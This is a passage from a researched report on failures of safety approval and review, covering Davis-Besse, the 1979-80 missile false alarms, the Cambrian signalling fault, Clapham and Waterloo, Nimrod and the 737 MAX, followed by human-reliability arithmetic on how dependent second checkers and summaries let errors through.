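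FirstEnergy, the company that ran Davis-Besse, wanted to keep the reactor running until it was due to refuel at the end of March 2002. The NRC's staff drafted an order to close the plant by December, then compromised on a shutdown in mid-February. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examines that decision and the years before it.

The NRC (2004) told GAO in its reply that the staff had relied on what FirstEnergy reported about the head, including earlier leaks, repairs and cleaning. They understood that the company had tried to remove boric acid from the head during previous shutdowns. This mattered because acid that leaks onto a clean head dries into harmless crystals, and six other plants with reactors from the same manufacturer had found nothing worse. The staff therefore focused on the danger that a cracked nozzle would break off. They estimated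 the added chance of damage to the reactor core during the delay at about one in 200,000.

GAO and the NRC later argued about this figure. GAO's consultants thought the relevant number was an annual rate about ten times higher, which would have exceeded the NRC's guideline. The NRC replied that the annual rate was an intermediate step, which assumed a full year of operation when the delay was only about seven weeks. Neither figure allowed for corrosion of the head. FirstEnergy's account had left it out, and the omission was even harder to see in a probability. The consultants gave this omission as the main reason the estimate was too low, and the NRC answered that any risk assessment assumes complete and accurate information from the company.

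The head was in fact far from clean. At the refuelling shutdown in 2000, workers had left boric acid on it because the restart schedule limited how much they could clean, although work orders and later company reports indicated that they had finished the job. The head was also hard to inspect because staff had to look through five-by-seven-inch openings. Mainly because of the cost, FirstEnergy had put off for more than a decade a modification that would have given them a better view.

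The NRC keeps inspectors permanently at each plant, and they had the best chance to look further. A FirstEnergy official said that during the 2000 shutdown he showed one of the two inspectors at Davis-Besse a report with photographs of rust-coloured boric acid on the head. The inspector did not remember seeing it, but had no reason to doubt the official. He told GAO that the photographs would not have worried him at the time, because he did not know what the rust might mean and assumed that the company would deal with it before restarting. The second inspector, who reviewed all such reports, did not recall this one either. As with the battery readings at Arkansas Nuclear One, access to the source record did not ensure that reviewers recognised the problem.

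There were other signs. Boric acid clogged the filters of the plant's radiation monitors hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002, and workers had to clean the air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Leakage from unknown sources had risen from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25. But the limit was one gallon a minute, so the inspectors did not regard the leak as a significant safety concern. FirstEnergy later estimated that the leak that caused the worst corrosion was only 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit.

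These signs disappeared from the NRC's inspection reports after spring 2000, when the agency restricted the reports to issues of more than minor significance. A leak within the limit did not qualify. The inspectors at the plant still knew about the signs, but a specialist at headquarters who might have recognised them would not have found them in the reports. In this instance nobody was hiding the important evidence, and it was left out because of a rule that seemed sensible.

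Only a direct inspection of the head, with the reactor shut down, could have shown whether it was leaking. GAO describes this as a Catch-22, because the agency believed it needed proof of a leak to order a shutdown.

FirstEnergy stopped the reactor in February 2002. In March its workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the head and found three cracked nozzles and a cavity the size of a pineapple. The acid had eaten through the thick steel to a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed to hold the pressure and had begun to bulge and crack. The NRC preliminarily estimated that the head could have lasted another two to 13 months. The plant stayed shut for two years, which cost about $640 million. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC.

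In December 2002, the NRC's Inspector General reported that the agency had made its decision "in large part" to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The Inspector General also said that the agency seemed to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant, and that the staff had not documented the analysis behind their decision.

Meserve (2003), the commission's chairman, replied within days on behalf of all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*. He rejected four of the findings and accepted part of the fifth, agreeing that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner. He pointed out that the relevant experts had unanimously found no significant safety concern, that the original request allowed companies to justify a later date, and that the cracks turned out to be of the size and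 type the staff had predicted. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the staff by the corrosion, which they had not known about.

Meserve has a point about the cracks, since GAO also found that they matched the staff's predictions. But this shows only that the staff correctly answered the question they asked, which did not cover the greater danger. The criticism about proof depends less on hindsight. According to GAO, the NRC already believed in 2001 that Davis-Besse was in all likelihood leaking, which its licence did not allow, and a FirstEnergy manager had agreed that leakage was likely. Meserve replies that the draft order rested on a different legal basis, which did not require absolute proof, and that the agency would have issued it if FirstEnergy had failed to make its case.

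The NRC also told GAO that it has to rely heavily on companies, and pointed to their legal duty to supply complete and accurate information. The agency's own task force had found FirstEnergy's answers inconsistent with other information, and thought that correct information might have led the NRC to find the damage a few months earlier. GAO responded that oversight should not place "undue reliance" on this duty. The duty would be a weak safeguard on its own, because it lets the government punish a company afterwards but does not help an approver notice missing information. It also does not explain why the photographs raised no alarm, if the official did show them to the inspector.

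The approval probably made less difference than the argument about it suggests. As the NRC noted, a shutdown on 31 December would have revealed the same corrosion. The decision let the corrosion continue for about seven more weeks, but inspectors had already been missing it for at least four years.

### The missile warnings of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers had to decide within minutes how far to prepare for nuclear war. The data came from a training scenario that had got into the live warning system by mistake, but nothing on the screens showed this.

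Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations that were supposed to have detected the missiles. None had detected any, so the officers called off the alert. By then fighters had taken off, and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off without the president on board.

Another false alarm occurred on 3 June 1980. Screens showed incoming missiles in numbers that kept changing, and bomber crews started their engines. Again, officers established that the sensors had detected no attack. The same fault caused another alarm three days later. A computer chip had failed in a communications device that sent routine messages to the command centres to show that the line was working. These messages normally reported zero missiles, but the chip replaced some of the zeros with other digits. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the alarms for the Senate in 1980, and Congress's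 audit office published its own report the following year.

The check worked because the sensors did not depend on the part that had failed. The training data and the faulty chip affected what appeared on the screens, but the stations could still report what they had detected. Mitsubishi's check was not independent in this way, because it compared one set of FIT-III results with another. The officers could also get an answer in minutes, while the NRC would have had to shut down the Davis-Besse reactor to get one.

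The officers had an easier task in one respect, though, because a warning of hundreds of missiles is a definite claim that has to be checked, and they knew exactly whom to ask. If the fault had hidden a real attack, they would have had much less reason to call anyone.

### What these investigations cannot measure

Investigators studied San Onofre and Davis-Besse because something had gone wrong there, and did not review the many approvals that caused no trouble. With tens of thousands of 50.59 decisions a year, even a very reliable process would produce a few bad cases.

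The former director of the NRC's reactor office made a version of this argument to the NRC Office of the Inspector General. The agency had looked back over 12 years of 50.59 reviews and counted 138 findings, all of low safety significance, and it had not had similar trouble with the other plants that replaced their steam generators. This is some evidence that disastrous approvals are rare, but weaker evidence that unsound ones are, because the count includes only errors that inspectors noticed. The 2009 inspection of San Onofre's package added none to the count.

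Hindsight is harder to remove. The NRC Office of the Inspector General asked two experts to read the San Onofre package after the plant had closed. Both found serious weaknesses that the 2009 team had not reported, and one said he would have told Edison its documentation was inadequate. They may well be right, but they already knew that the steam generators had failed. Even with that knowledge, one of them could not tell from the package whether Edison had needed a licence amendment. The regional manager who was sure that reviewers would have questioned the steam figure was also speaking after the leak.

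The photographs from Davis-Besse have the same problem. They look alarming beside a picture of the cavity, but in 2000 they were part of one report among the several hundred a plant typically produces each month on things that need attention.

The investigators also had to rely on people's memories. The leader of the 2009 inspection could not remember whether her team had looked at the steam generator package. Another member did not recall taking part in the inspection, although the leader confirmed that he had.

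A fairer test, which none of these investigations ran, would give the San Onofre package and packages for changes that turned out well to inspectors who had never heard of the leak, and count how often they questioned each.

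## Investigations of rail and aircraft approvals

The approvers at San Onofre and Davis-Besse relied on documents written weeks or years earlier. Signallers in Wales relied on an incorrect live computer display when they approved the restart of their railway.

### Missing speed limits on the Cambrian line

The Cambrian lines run from Shrewsbury in England to the Welsh coast. Since 2011, a pilot system has replaced the signals beside the track. A computer at the control centre in Machynlleth radios each train permission to proceed and a maximum speed, which the driver sees on a screen in the cab. In October 2017 the lines had seven temporary speed restrictions, all to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming.

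*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) is the official account by the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), which investigates railway accidents in the UK. Just after 23:00 on 19 October, the radio computer detected a conflict between the permissions it had given to trains and restarted itself, as it did 10 to 12 times a year as a precaution. The computer kept the temporary restrictions in volatile memory, so the restart wiped them. A separate restriction server should then have sent them again but did not. The signallers' screen nevertheless showed every restriction in place, and at about 23:19 the signallers allowed normal running to resume.

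This could happen because of how three programs inside the server worked. One exchanged data with the radio computer, another with the signallers' screen, and a third passed restrictions between the other two. The third program also compared what the signallers had entered with what the radio computer reported, and the screen showed green flags if the two agreed and red flags if they did not.

RAIB concluded that the middle program had stopped, probably because of a corrupted database. Nobody can be certain, because staff overwrote the logs while restoring the service. The two outer programs checked their own connections every half second and found them working, but nothing monitored the middle program. With that program stopped, the server sent no restrictions to the radio computer and no signal to the screen that they were missing. The screen received an update only when something changed,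 so it kept showing the green flags from before the restart.

The signallers followed their procedure. They compared the screen with a printed list of restrictions, found that everything matched, and clicked a button to release the trains. The software should have disabled this button if the data disagreed, but the same failure left it active.

There were two small clues. In a normal restart, the flags turn red, disappear, and come back green one at a time, but after this failure they all came back green at once. An error message would also have appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally worked. The procedure did not require signallers to watch the flags reload, and neither their training nor the manual mentioned the message.

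The next morning, three trains ran over the affected line and their drivers reported nothing. The fourth went through a 30 km/h restriction near Barmouth at about 80 km/h, and its driver then reported a fault with the information on his cab screen. A technician investigated and found that none of the trains was receiving any temporary speed restrictions.

Drivers have to read a weekly notice that lists the restrictions, and this one had applied since 2014, so all four drivers had a source of information that did not pass through the faulty server. RAIB notes that staff rely heavily on the speeds the system gives them, and that this may override what they remember from the notices. Four drivers are far too few to estimate a rate, but the first three reported nothing, which looks like automation bias in ordinary work.

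### How the design passed its reviews

European standards grade safety functions from level 1 to level 4. Speed restrictions on the Cambrian lines needed level 4, which corresponds to about one dangerous failure in a billion hours. The restriction server was built only to level 2. Its supplier, Ansaldo STS, meant the signallers' check of the screen to make up the difference.

That check could work only if the information on the screen travelled by a different route from the restrictions, but both went through the middle program. The failure that created the error therefore also hid it from the people checking for it, which is an extreme form of dependence.

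Nobody had written down that the two routes had to be separate. The specifications required the screen to show the actual restrictions at all times, but did not define how. Engineers in France wrote the software requirements and a team in Spain wrote the software, and RAIB thinks the Spanish team probably did not know that the routes had to be separate.

The hazard log listed an incorrect display as a hazard and included a safety requirement that the screen always match the data in the radio computer. The project's records linked that requirement to validation test 27, but the test could not show that the software met it. A reviewer who checked only that every requirement had a test would have missed this, because discovering it required reading the test and asking what it proved.

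The independent safety assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, came close to identifying the problem. Ansaldo had adapted the server from one it was developing for a French high-speed line, and the assessor had not seen an independent assessment of that version. The assessor raised this gap as an observation in its most serious category.

Ansaldo replied that the French railway, SNCF, had not asked for a safety case for the server alone, and instead sent SNCF's review of a document on the whole French signalling system. The review had raised five issues about the server, all since closed. The assessor accepted this response and closed its own observation.

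The French system was still unfinished. Its signallers had no restriction terminal of their own, so a check after every restart would have been awkward. Ansaldo avoided this by moving the restrictions into memory that survives a restart. This also removed the weakness, which nobody seems to have recognised. Neither the assessor nor Network Rail, the customer, knew about the change. The Cambrian safety report stated that the French product met its safety requirements, but did not mention that its design was incomplete.

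A Network Rail panel gave the final approval, based on the safety documents and the issues the assessor had identified. RAIB thinks the panel might have asked for more assurance if the assessor had left its observation open. Network Rail also reviewed the requirements as the customer. RAIB believes Network Rail should have recognised the gaps, but probably lacked the experience to do so because the technology was so new to Britain. Neither Network Rail's expert groups nor the assessor had instructions to examine the server's requirements critically.

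The signallers' check may even have made the system less safe. Ansaldo could have fitted the Cambrian computer with the more durable memory after the line opened, but it told investigators that it had thought this unnecessary because the signallers were checking the screen.

Network Rail has used the new memory since May 2022. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024), a letter from the rail regulator, reports that tests showed the 2017 failure could no longer occur. But the case for the software's integrity rests on compliance with software development standards. The tests were not a significant part of it, because conventional testing cannot fully guarantee how software will behave. The fix's approvers therefore still relied mostly on an argument, though the new design no longer depends on signallers to catch a failed upload.

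### Wires that were missing from the drawings

Unlike the weakness on the Cambrian line, which was in the design that reviewers were assessing, the dangerous wiring at Clapham Junction and Waterloo was not part of the approved design.

The Clapham Junction collision in London on 12 December 1988 killed 35 people and injured 484, according to *Collision at London Waterloo, 15 August 2017* (RAIB, 2018), in which RAIB's chief inspector compares the two accidents. During resignalling work about two weeks earlier, a technician had disconnected an old wire at one end only. The loose end later touched its former terminal and fed current to a relay that should have been off. A signal then let a train into a stretch of track that another train already occupied.

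*Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989), the public inquiry's report, found that nobody had carried out an independent wire count. RAILTARGET, a rail news site, judges that a rigorous count would probably have caught the wire that made the signal malfunction. A functional test was much less likely to catch it, because the wire seems to have moved into contact only when other work disturbed it the day before the accident. Until then, the signal would have behaved correctly.

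The Waterloo accident on 15 August 2017 was much less serious. A passenger train leaving the station hit a stationary engineering train at 13 mph, and RAIB (2018) reported no injuries. The passenger train had a green signal even though a set of points (movable rails that direct trains from one track to another) was in the wrong position. The signalling system should have detected this and kept the signal red.

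During a project to enlarge the station, testers had been using a desk that could simulate the position of these points. Designers later changed the circuits, and the desk stopped simulating the points correctly. Modern Railways' *A temporary wire left in place was the cause* explains that somebody then modified the wiring in the relay room over the weekend of 12 and 13 August to get the desk working again. The extra wiring was still there on the Tuesday, and it caused the signalling system to register the points as correctly set.

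The existing drawings of the interlocking, the equipment that prevents conflicting or unsafe routes, were also incomplete. RAIB's investigation slides, *Collision at London Waterloo*, show that the drawings left out the temporary wires for the test desk. An engineer who used them to plan a change to the circuits would not have seen that the desk was affected.

After Clapham, the industry tightened its rules on design and testing. RAIB later counted six incidents in which people had applied those rules incorrectly and compromised a train control system. The incidents include Waterloo and a 2021 derailment at Dalwhinnie in Scotland.

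In October 2022, a signalling fault allowed two trains into the same section at South Wingfield in Derbyshire. Workers had crossed the wires when reconnecting a cable the night before, and a tester then checked the signal but did not find the mistake. RAIB's *Two trains in the same signal section at South Wingfield* (2023) attributes the missed mistake to time pressure and workload, and possibly to unfamiliarity with the equipment. Network Rail had been checking the quality of its own staff's testing, but not yet that of contractors' testers.

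It is hard to tell whether practice has improved since then. Stewart (2024) reported in October that three of the five South Wingfield recommendations were still open. A year later, *Wrong side signalling failure and derailment at Dalwhinnie, Badenoch and Strathspey* (Stewart, 2025) listed the first four of them as closed. A recommendation is closed when the regulator is satisfied with the response, which is weaker evidence of improvement than a test of whether staff now find crossed wires.

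Signalling wiring was not among the main themes of RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), but the chief inspector warns there that a missing theme does not show that a risk is low. *Wellington Station signalling power outage, 27 March 2025*, from New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission (TAIC), found that a project had not fully applied design standards and that an alarm had not drawn attention to a fault. The result was a power loss that stopped trains, rather than a signal that wrongly let one through, so the case is little help in judging the risk from signalling wiring.

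A more relevant case may come from the Cambrian lines themselves. RAIB is examining a "wrong side failure", one that leaves the railway less protected than it should be, of the cab signalling near Welshpool on 15 September 2026. It has not yet published any findings.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, serial number XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air pipe in a compartment beside one of the tanks.

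The Ministry of Defence had commissioned a safety case that should have dealt with this danger. BAE Systems, the company responsible for the design, prepared it for the ministry's Nimrod team between 2002 and 2005. The defence research company QinetiQ was the team's independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, examined their work in the official report *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

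Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and about 30 per cent "unclassified", many of them with only a vague note that more work was needed. At the 2004 handover meetings, BAE did not disclose these figures and gave the impression that it had finished the task. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully and QinetiQ's representatives had not read them at all, but both organisations supported signing off the work.

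In effect, the approvers' evidence was the presentation at the meeting, although the reports behind it were available. Anyone who counted the entries marked "open" in those reports would have known that the work was incomplete, even without understanding fuel systems.

The adviser's signature made matters worse because it suggested that a second organisation had checked the reports. Haddon-Cave traced much of the carelessness to an assumption that an aircraft with some 30 years of service must be safe. Anyone who believed this would have seen the safety case as paperwork and had little reason to read it.

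Reading the reports might still not have saved XV230. The ministry's team later went through the outstanding hazards and rated the fire risk from the hot pipe as tolerable, which Haddon-Cave considered plainly wrong. A careful reader would have found that the safety case was unfinished. But to see that this hazard could destroy an aircraft, the reader also needed an accurate account of how the pipe worked, and the hazard's entry contained factual errors.

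Haddon-Cave recommended that safety cases be shorter and easier to understand, which would make approvers more likely to read them. But a shorter account can also omit hazards. The shortest account of the Nimrod work, given at the handover meeting, left out the hazards that were still open.

### The 737 MAX and a change the assessment did not include

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high relative to the airflow. A software function called MCAS responded by moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down, and did so again after the pilots corrected it.

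Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It activated only when the aircraft had both a high angle to the airflow and a high g-force, and it could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also needed MCAS at low speed, and Boeing extended the function in 2016. Boeing removed the g-force condition because an aircraft approaching a stall at low speed may experience no unusual g-force. It also raised the limit on tail movement to 2.5 degrees because the tail has less effect at low speed.

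Each step was a reasonable response to the handling problem. Together, the steps produced a function that could activate in ordinary low-speed flight based on one sensor's readings and move the tail more than four times as far as before.

The safety assessment Boeing had given the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, still described the 0.6-degree version. The US Department of Transportation's Inspector General reported in a 2020 timeline of the certification that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided what training pilots would need did not.

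The *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), by a panel of American and foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing's certification documents did not present MCAS as one complete function. Information about it went in pieces to groups that had little contact with each other. The FAA had also delegated much of the detailed approval work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf.

The regulator's specialists therefore did not review the more powerful version as a whole or consider what would happen if a single sensor failed at low speed and MCAS kept activating. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had simulated an unwanted MCAS movement but not the sensor fault that might cause it, so the test pilots did not face the other cockpit warnings that such a fault would set off.

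After the second crash, the FAA said the change to MCAS had not triggered a new safety assessment because it did not affect the most critical phase of flight, which the agency considered to be cruising at higher speeds. That explanation is reasonable if MCAS activates once and the pilot promptly corrects it, but much less convincing if MCAS activates repeatedly while the crew is dealing with several alarms.

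In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group responsible for pilot training about how MCAS worked. A jury acquitted one of the two in 2022. Neither the FAA's training report nor the manuals and training materials that American airlines used mentioned MCAS.

### What a more careful reader could have caught

| Approval | What was wrong with the evidence | Could a careful reader of the same evidence have caught it? |
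|---|---|---|
| Restarting trains on the Cambrian line | The screen showed old data as current | Almost certainly not |
| The Cambrian system's design | Documents omitted a requirement and relied on an unfinished product | Possibly, with expert knowledge |
| Wiring at Clapham Junction and Waterloo | The drawings did not show the dangerous wiring | No, somebody had to look at the wires |
| The Nimrod safety case | Approvers had not properly read the reports | Yes, at least that it was unfinished |
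| MCAS on the 737 MAX | The assessment described an earlier version | Not the increase in authority |

The Nimrod case is the only one in which ordinary diligence would clearly have given reviewers enough grounds to refuse. The Cambrian signallers needed a reading from the radio computer that did not go through the restriction server, and concentrating harder would not have given them one. The control centre introduced such a check after the incident, using a separate data logger.

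The 737 MAX assessment is harder to classify. The figure of 0.6 degrees was correct when Boeing wrote it but wrong by the time the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Comparing the document with the current software or asking the flight-test staff would have exposed the error, but rereading the document would not have. The dependence on one sensor was easier to question, and a Boeing engineer asked about it in a 2015 email, before the company gave MCAS more authority.

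The Cambrian design lies somewhere in between. An expert could have asked whether the screen and the restrictions shared a route, though this is easier to see in hindsight. The assessor read carefully but closed its observation without establishing how closely SNCF had examined the server or whether the design would change.

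## What theory says about second checkers and summaries

QinetiQ's signature on the Nimrod safety case and the signallers' check of their screen on the Cambrian lines added little protection, though both looked like a second layer of it. The value of a second check often depends more on how often both checkers miss the same errors than on the second checker's skill. Engineers who estimate the risk of nuclear accidents have had to quantify this overlap, and their arithmetic applies to other approvals too.

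### The arithmetic of two checkers

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people will make mistakes in a given task. The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) describes the field's best-known method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP).

Suppose a second checker working alone would miss a share N of all errors. THERP gives the chance that she will miss an error the first checker missed, for five levels of dependence between the two checkers. The table's last two columns show the share of all errors that both miss if the first checker misses 10 per cent.

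| Dependence | Chance that the second checker misses what the first missed | Both miss, if N is 10% | Both miss, if N is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 0.1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 1.45% | 0.6% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 5.5% | 5.05% |
| Complete | 1 | 10% | 10% |

With high dependence and N at 10 per cent, for example, the second checker misses 55 per cent of the errors that reach her. The first checker misses 10 per cent of all errors, so 5.5 per cent get past both.

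Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five formulas are versions of a single one, a + (1 − a)N, where a is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. The value a can be read as the share of the first checker's misses that the second is bound to repeat. She misses the rest at the rate N, as she would if she were checking alone.

In the last column, the second checker is ten times better than in the column before. If the two checkers are independent, this cuts the errors that both miss by a factor of ten. If they are highly dependent, it cuts them only from 5.5 to 5.05 per cent. An organisation with highly dependent checkers would therefore gain much more by separating them than by hiring a better second checker.

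The formulas also show how adding a second checker could lead to more being missed. If the first checker relaxes because somebody else will look later, and her miss rate rises from 10 to more than about 18 per cent, she and a highly dependent second checker will together miss more than she used to miss alone. Swain and Guttmann call it a misconception that people become this careless when they expect a check, and knew of no such case in the work they studied. They are probably right where the second check is independent, because the first checker's miss rate would then have to rise tenfold. With high dependence, a rise of about four-fifths is enough, and that is easier to imagine.

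### How much of this is judgement

Swain and Guttmann estimate that a checker using a written procedure misses 10 per cent of errors, and one without written material misses 20 per cent. They put the figure at 5 per cent for an unusual one-off check, such as a supervisor watching a novice, and 1 per cent for a hands-on check that involves taking a measurement. For a second checker of routine work, they assume high dependence and a miss rate of 50 per cent, and they advise analysts to give no credit for a third checker.

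These figures rest largely on judgement. Swain and Guttmann had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from studies of factory inspectors and their own experience of weapons production. The 10 per cent figure came from an earlier reactor safety study, and they kept it because they found no data to justify changing it. They halved it for one-off checks and doubled it for checks without written material. Their uncertainty ranges are wide, from 5 to 50 per cent for a check with a written procedure and from 10 to 90 per cent for one without.

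The factory inspectors found between 30 and 90 per cent of defects, and did worst when defects were rare. This matters for approvals, because most changes are sound. The estimates also assume that the checker can see the state of the equipment directly and does not have to interpret anything. Checking a steam flow calculation is harder, so the 10 per cent figure may well be optimistic for that task.

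The dependence levels have even less support. Swain and Guttmann describe them as interim values. They had tried setting the three middle levels at roughly 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the way from independence to complete dependence, but decided this made low dependence much too different from none. Yang and Park found no documented technical basis for the values they chose instead, although analysts have used the equations unchanged for more than four decades.

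Yang and Park estimated dependence from the errors of students starting up a simulated reactor. In one pair of steps, five of 15 students failed the first step, and one of those five also failed the second. Yang and Park assumed that if the steps were independent, a student would fail the second once in 1,000 attempts, which makes the degree of dependence about 20 per cent. Across eight pairs of steps, the estimates ranged from 20 to 100 per cent, all above THERP's moderate level of about 14 per cent.

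These results are a reason to distrust the lower levels, but they are not reliable enough to replace them. Only one or two students failed both steps in each pair. The list contains no pair in which nobody failed both, which may push the estimates up. The same student performed both steps, so the results provide little direct evidence about a second person.

An older experiment, which Swain and Guttmann take from Harris and Chaney's 1969 work on inspection, did use repeated checks. In an electronics plant, the first inspection found 45 per cent of the defects, the next two each found about 15 per cent more, and after the sixth, inspectors could find almost nothing more. If the 15 per cent refers to all the defects, the second inspection caught about 27 per cent of those the first had missed (15 of 55). An independent inspector of equal skill would have caught 45 per cent of them. This puts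 the dependence between the two inspections at about 39 per cent on the THERP scale, between moderate and high. The inspectors knew that they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge, so Swain and Guttmann expected repeated checks in ordinary work to do worse.

### Why checkers miss the same errors

Two checkers are more likely to fail together if they work close together in time and place, or have similar training, status and responsibilities. According to Swain and Guttmann, a checker who trusts the operator expects the work to be correct, and so will often miss an error in plain view.

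They illustrate the levels with a person checking his own tax return. If he adds a column of figures from top to bottom twice, he may well repeat his mistake. Adding from the bottom up the second time makes the second attempt more independent, and waiting a day makes it even more so. But if he misread an ambiguous instruction on the form, he will probably misread it again the next day. The delay DOE recommends between action and verification should therefore work better against slips than against misunderstandings.

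SPAR-H is a simpler method that borrows THERP's dependence levels. In *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, Whaley and Kelly (2012) argue that dependence between major actions comes from a mistaken view of the situation that persists from one action to the next. A new crew or a long gap doesn't guarantee independence, because a whole organisation can share the mistake. To break the dependence, people need new information good enough to change their minds.

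Whaley and Kelly give the example of a reactor that was losing cooling water during a shutdown. Suppose the operators disbelieve the falling level on their instruments. Once the water drops far enough, the pumps begin to fail and alarms sound, which would force the operators to reconsider. Whaley and Kelly therefore treat the operators' next decision as independent of their first mistake, although the same people make both. By the same reasoning, a second approver who receives only the first approver's page has no new information that could change her mind.

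The NRC's more recent guidance does not use fixed levels in its detailed analysis. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, ask analysts to work out how the first failure changes the conditions for the second action, for example because the two actions share staff, a location or a procedure. This takes more work than picking a level from a table, but it makes the analyst explain why two people would fail together. Kichline and colleagues wrote the guidance for operators' actions during accidents, so applying it to people who review documents extends it beyond that purpose.

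A checker can also depend on the person being checked much more in practice than the written procedure suggests. At an assembly plant that Swain and Guttmann describe, an inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque for a bolt in his own instructions and then watch the assembler's wrench reach it. Instead he asked the assembler what the figure should be. The assembler then tightened the bolt while looking at the inspector rather than the meter, and stopped when the inspector said it was fine. An analyst who assumed that this check caught 90 per cent of errors would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of ten. Independent checks seem to be rare in hospitals too. Human Reliability (2024) cites a study that found them in only 1 per cent of medicine administrations.

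Even checkers who never meet can be statistically dependent, because some errors are hard for everybody. Suppose that half of all errors are so obvious that nobody misses them, and that each checker misses 20 per cent of the other half. Each checker then misses 10 per cent overall. If they work entirely separately, both miss 2 per cent of all errors (half of 20 per cent of 20 per cent), twice the 1 per cent given by multiplying their overall miss rates. In the extreme case, everyone misses the same one error in ten and nobody misses the rest. The checkers are then completely dependent, and the second catches nothing that the first missed.

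### What no reader of the summary can see

A fact missing from a summary can be an invisible error of this kind. As with the pump software, a sound change and a faulty one can produce the same summary, and an approver who knows nothing else that differs between them is equally likely to approve either. If she refuses 5 per cent of such summaries, she will stop 5 per cent of the faulty changes and 5 per cent of the sound ones. If a second reader, working separately, also refuses 5 per cent, and either reader can stop a change, both figures rise to just under 10 per cent. More care or training could change how many of these summaries the readers refuse, but would not make them more likely to refuse a faulty change than a sound one.

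Swain and Guttmann give the example of a person who takes his records to a tax preparation firm. One of his expenses is wrong but believable. The firm can't find the error however often it checks its own arithmetic, because all of its work starts from his records.

The same thing happened in a radiotherapy room in 1991, in a case that Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, use to train NRC staff. A physicist picked up a patient's chart beside the control console and entered its treatment settings. The machine printed the settings, and the physicist and a doctor verified that the printout matched the chart, but the chart belonged to a different patient. Because the printed settings came from the chart, they would have matched it whichever patient was in the next room.

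The treatment had already begun when an observer happened to ask how long it would take. The doctor said about a minute and a half, but the physicist said more than 400 seconds. The doctor looked at the chart again and found the mistake. The patient's lips had received an unintended dose of radiation, although the hospital had seen no ill effects by the time investigators visited.

The question worked because the doctor's answer did not come from the chart on the console. Prior knowledge of the particular change, such as the engineer's memory of a tripped breaker, can help an approver in the same way. A list of required tests helps less directly, because it gives her questions to ask without the answers.

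Some faulty changes also make the summary contradict itself, which a sound change normally would not. For example, the San Onofre design documents gave two different distances between the tubes. Swain and Guttmann consider a technician who sets up his test equipment wrongly and then has to adjust three instruments in a row. One adjustment is normal, but needing a second should make him suspicious. They estimated that he would discover nine in ten small set-up errors and 999 in 1,000 large ones. These figures are guesses, but small errors plausibly go unnoticed more often because they look like normal variation. A summary that a computer generates from a single data file may offer fewer such clues, since its statements will tend to agree even when the file is wrong.

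The most general remedy is to open the source record. An example with invented numbers illustrates how much this helps. Suppose that a share v (60 per cent) of faulty changes leave some sign in the summary, and that one reader notices a share c (90 per cent) of those signs. She opens the source record for a share r of changes, and when she does, she finds a share f (half) of the faults that left no sign. The total catch rate is then vc + (1 − v)rf.

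| Arrangement | Faults with a sign caught, of 60 | Hidden faults caught, of 40 | Total caught, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader of the summary | 54 | 0 | 54 |
| Two readers, high dependence | 57 | 0 | 57 |
| Two readers, independent | 59 | 0 | 59 |
| One reader who opens the record for a quarter of changes | 54 | 5 | 59 |
| One reader who opens the record for every change | 54 | 20 | 74 |

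Readers who see only the summary can catch at most 60 of these faults, however many readers there are. One person who opens the record for a quarter of the changes does about as well as two fully independent readers of the summary, and better than two who influence each other. This comparison would change if most faults left a sign in the summary, or if the record were too long for anyone to find much in it. If nobody ran the generator test, f is zero for that fault even with the record open, unless the reader notices that the test is missing.

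### What silence reveals

An approver might try to learn something from what a summary leaves out. If the system's developer had a good result from the backup generator, the summary would surely include it, so perhaps its absence is bad news. Two economists published versions of this argument in 1981, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*.

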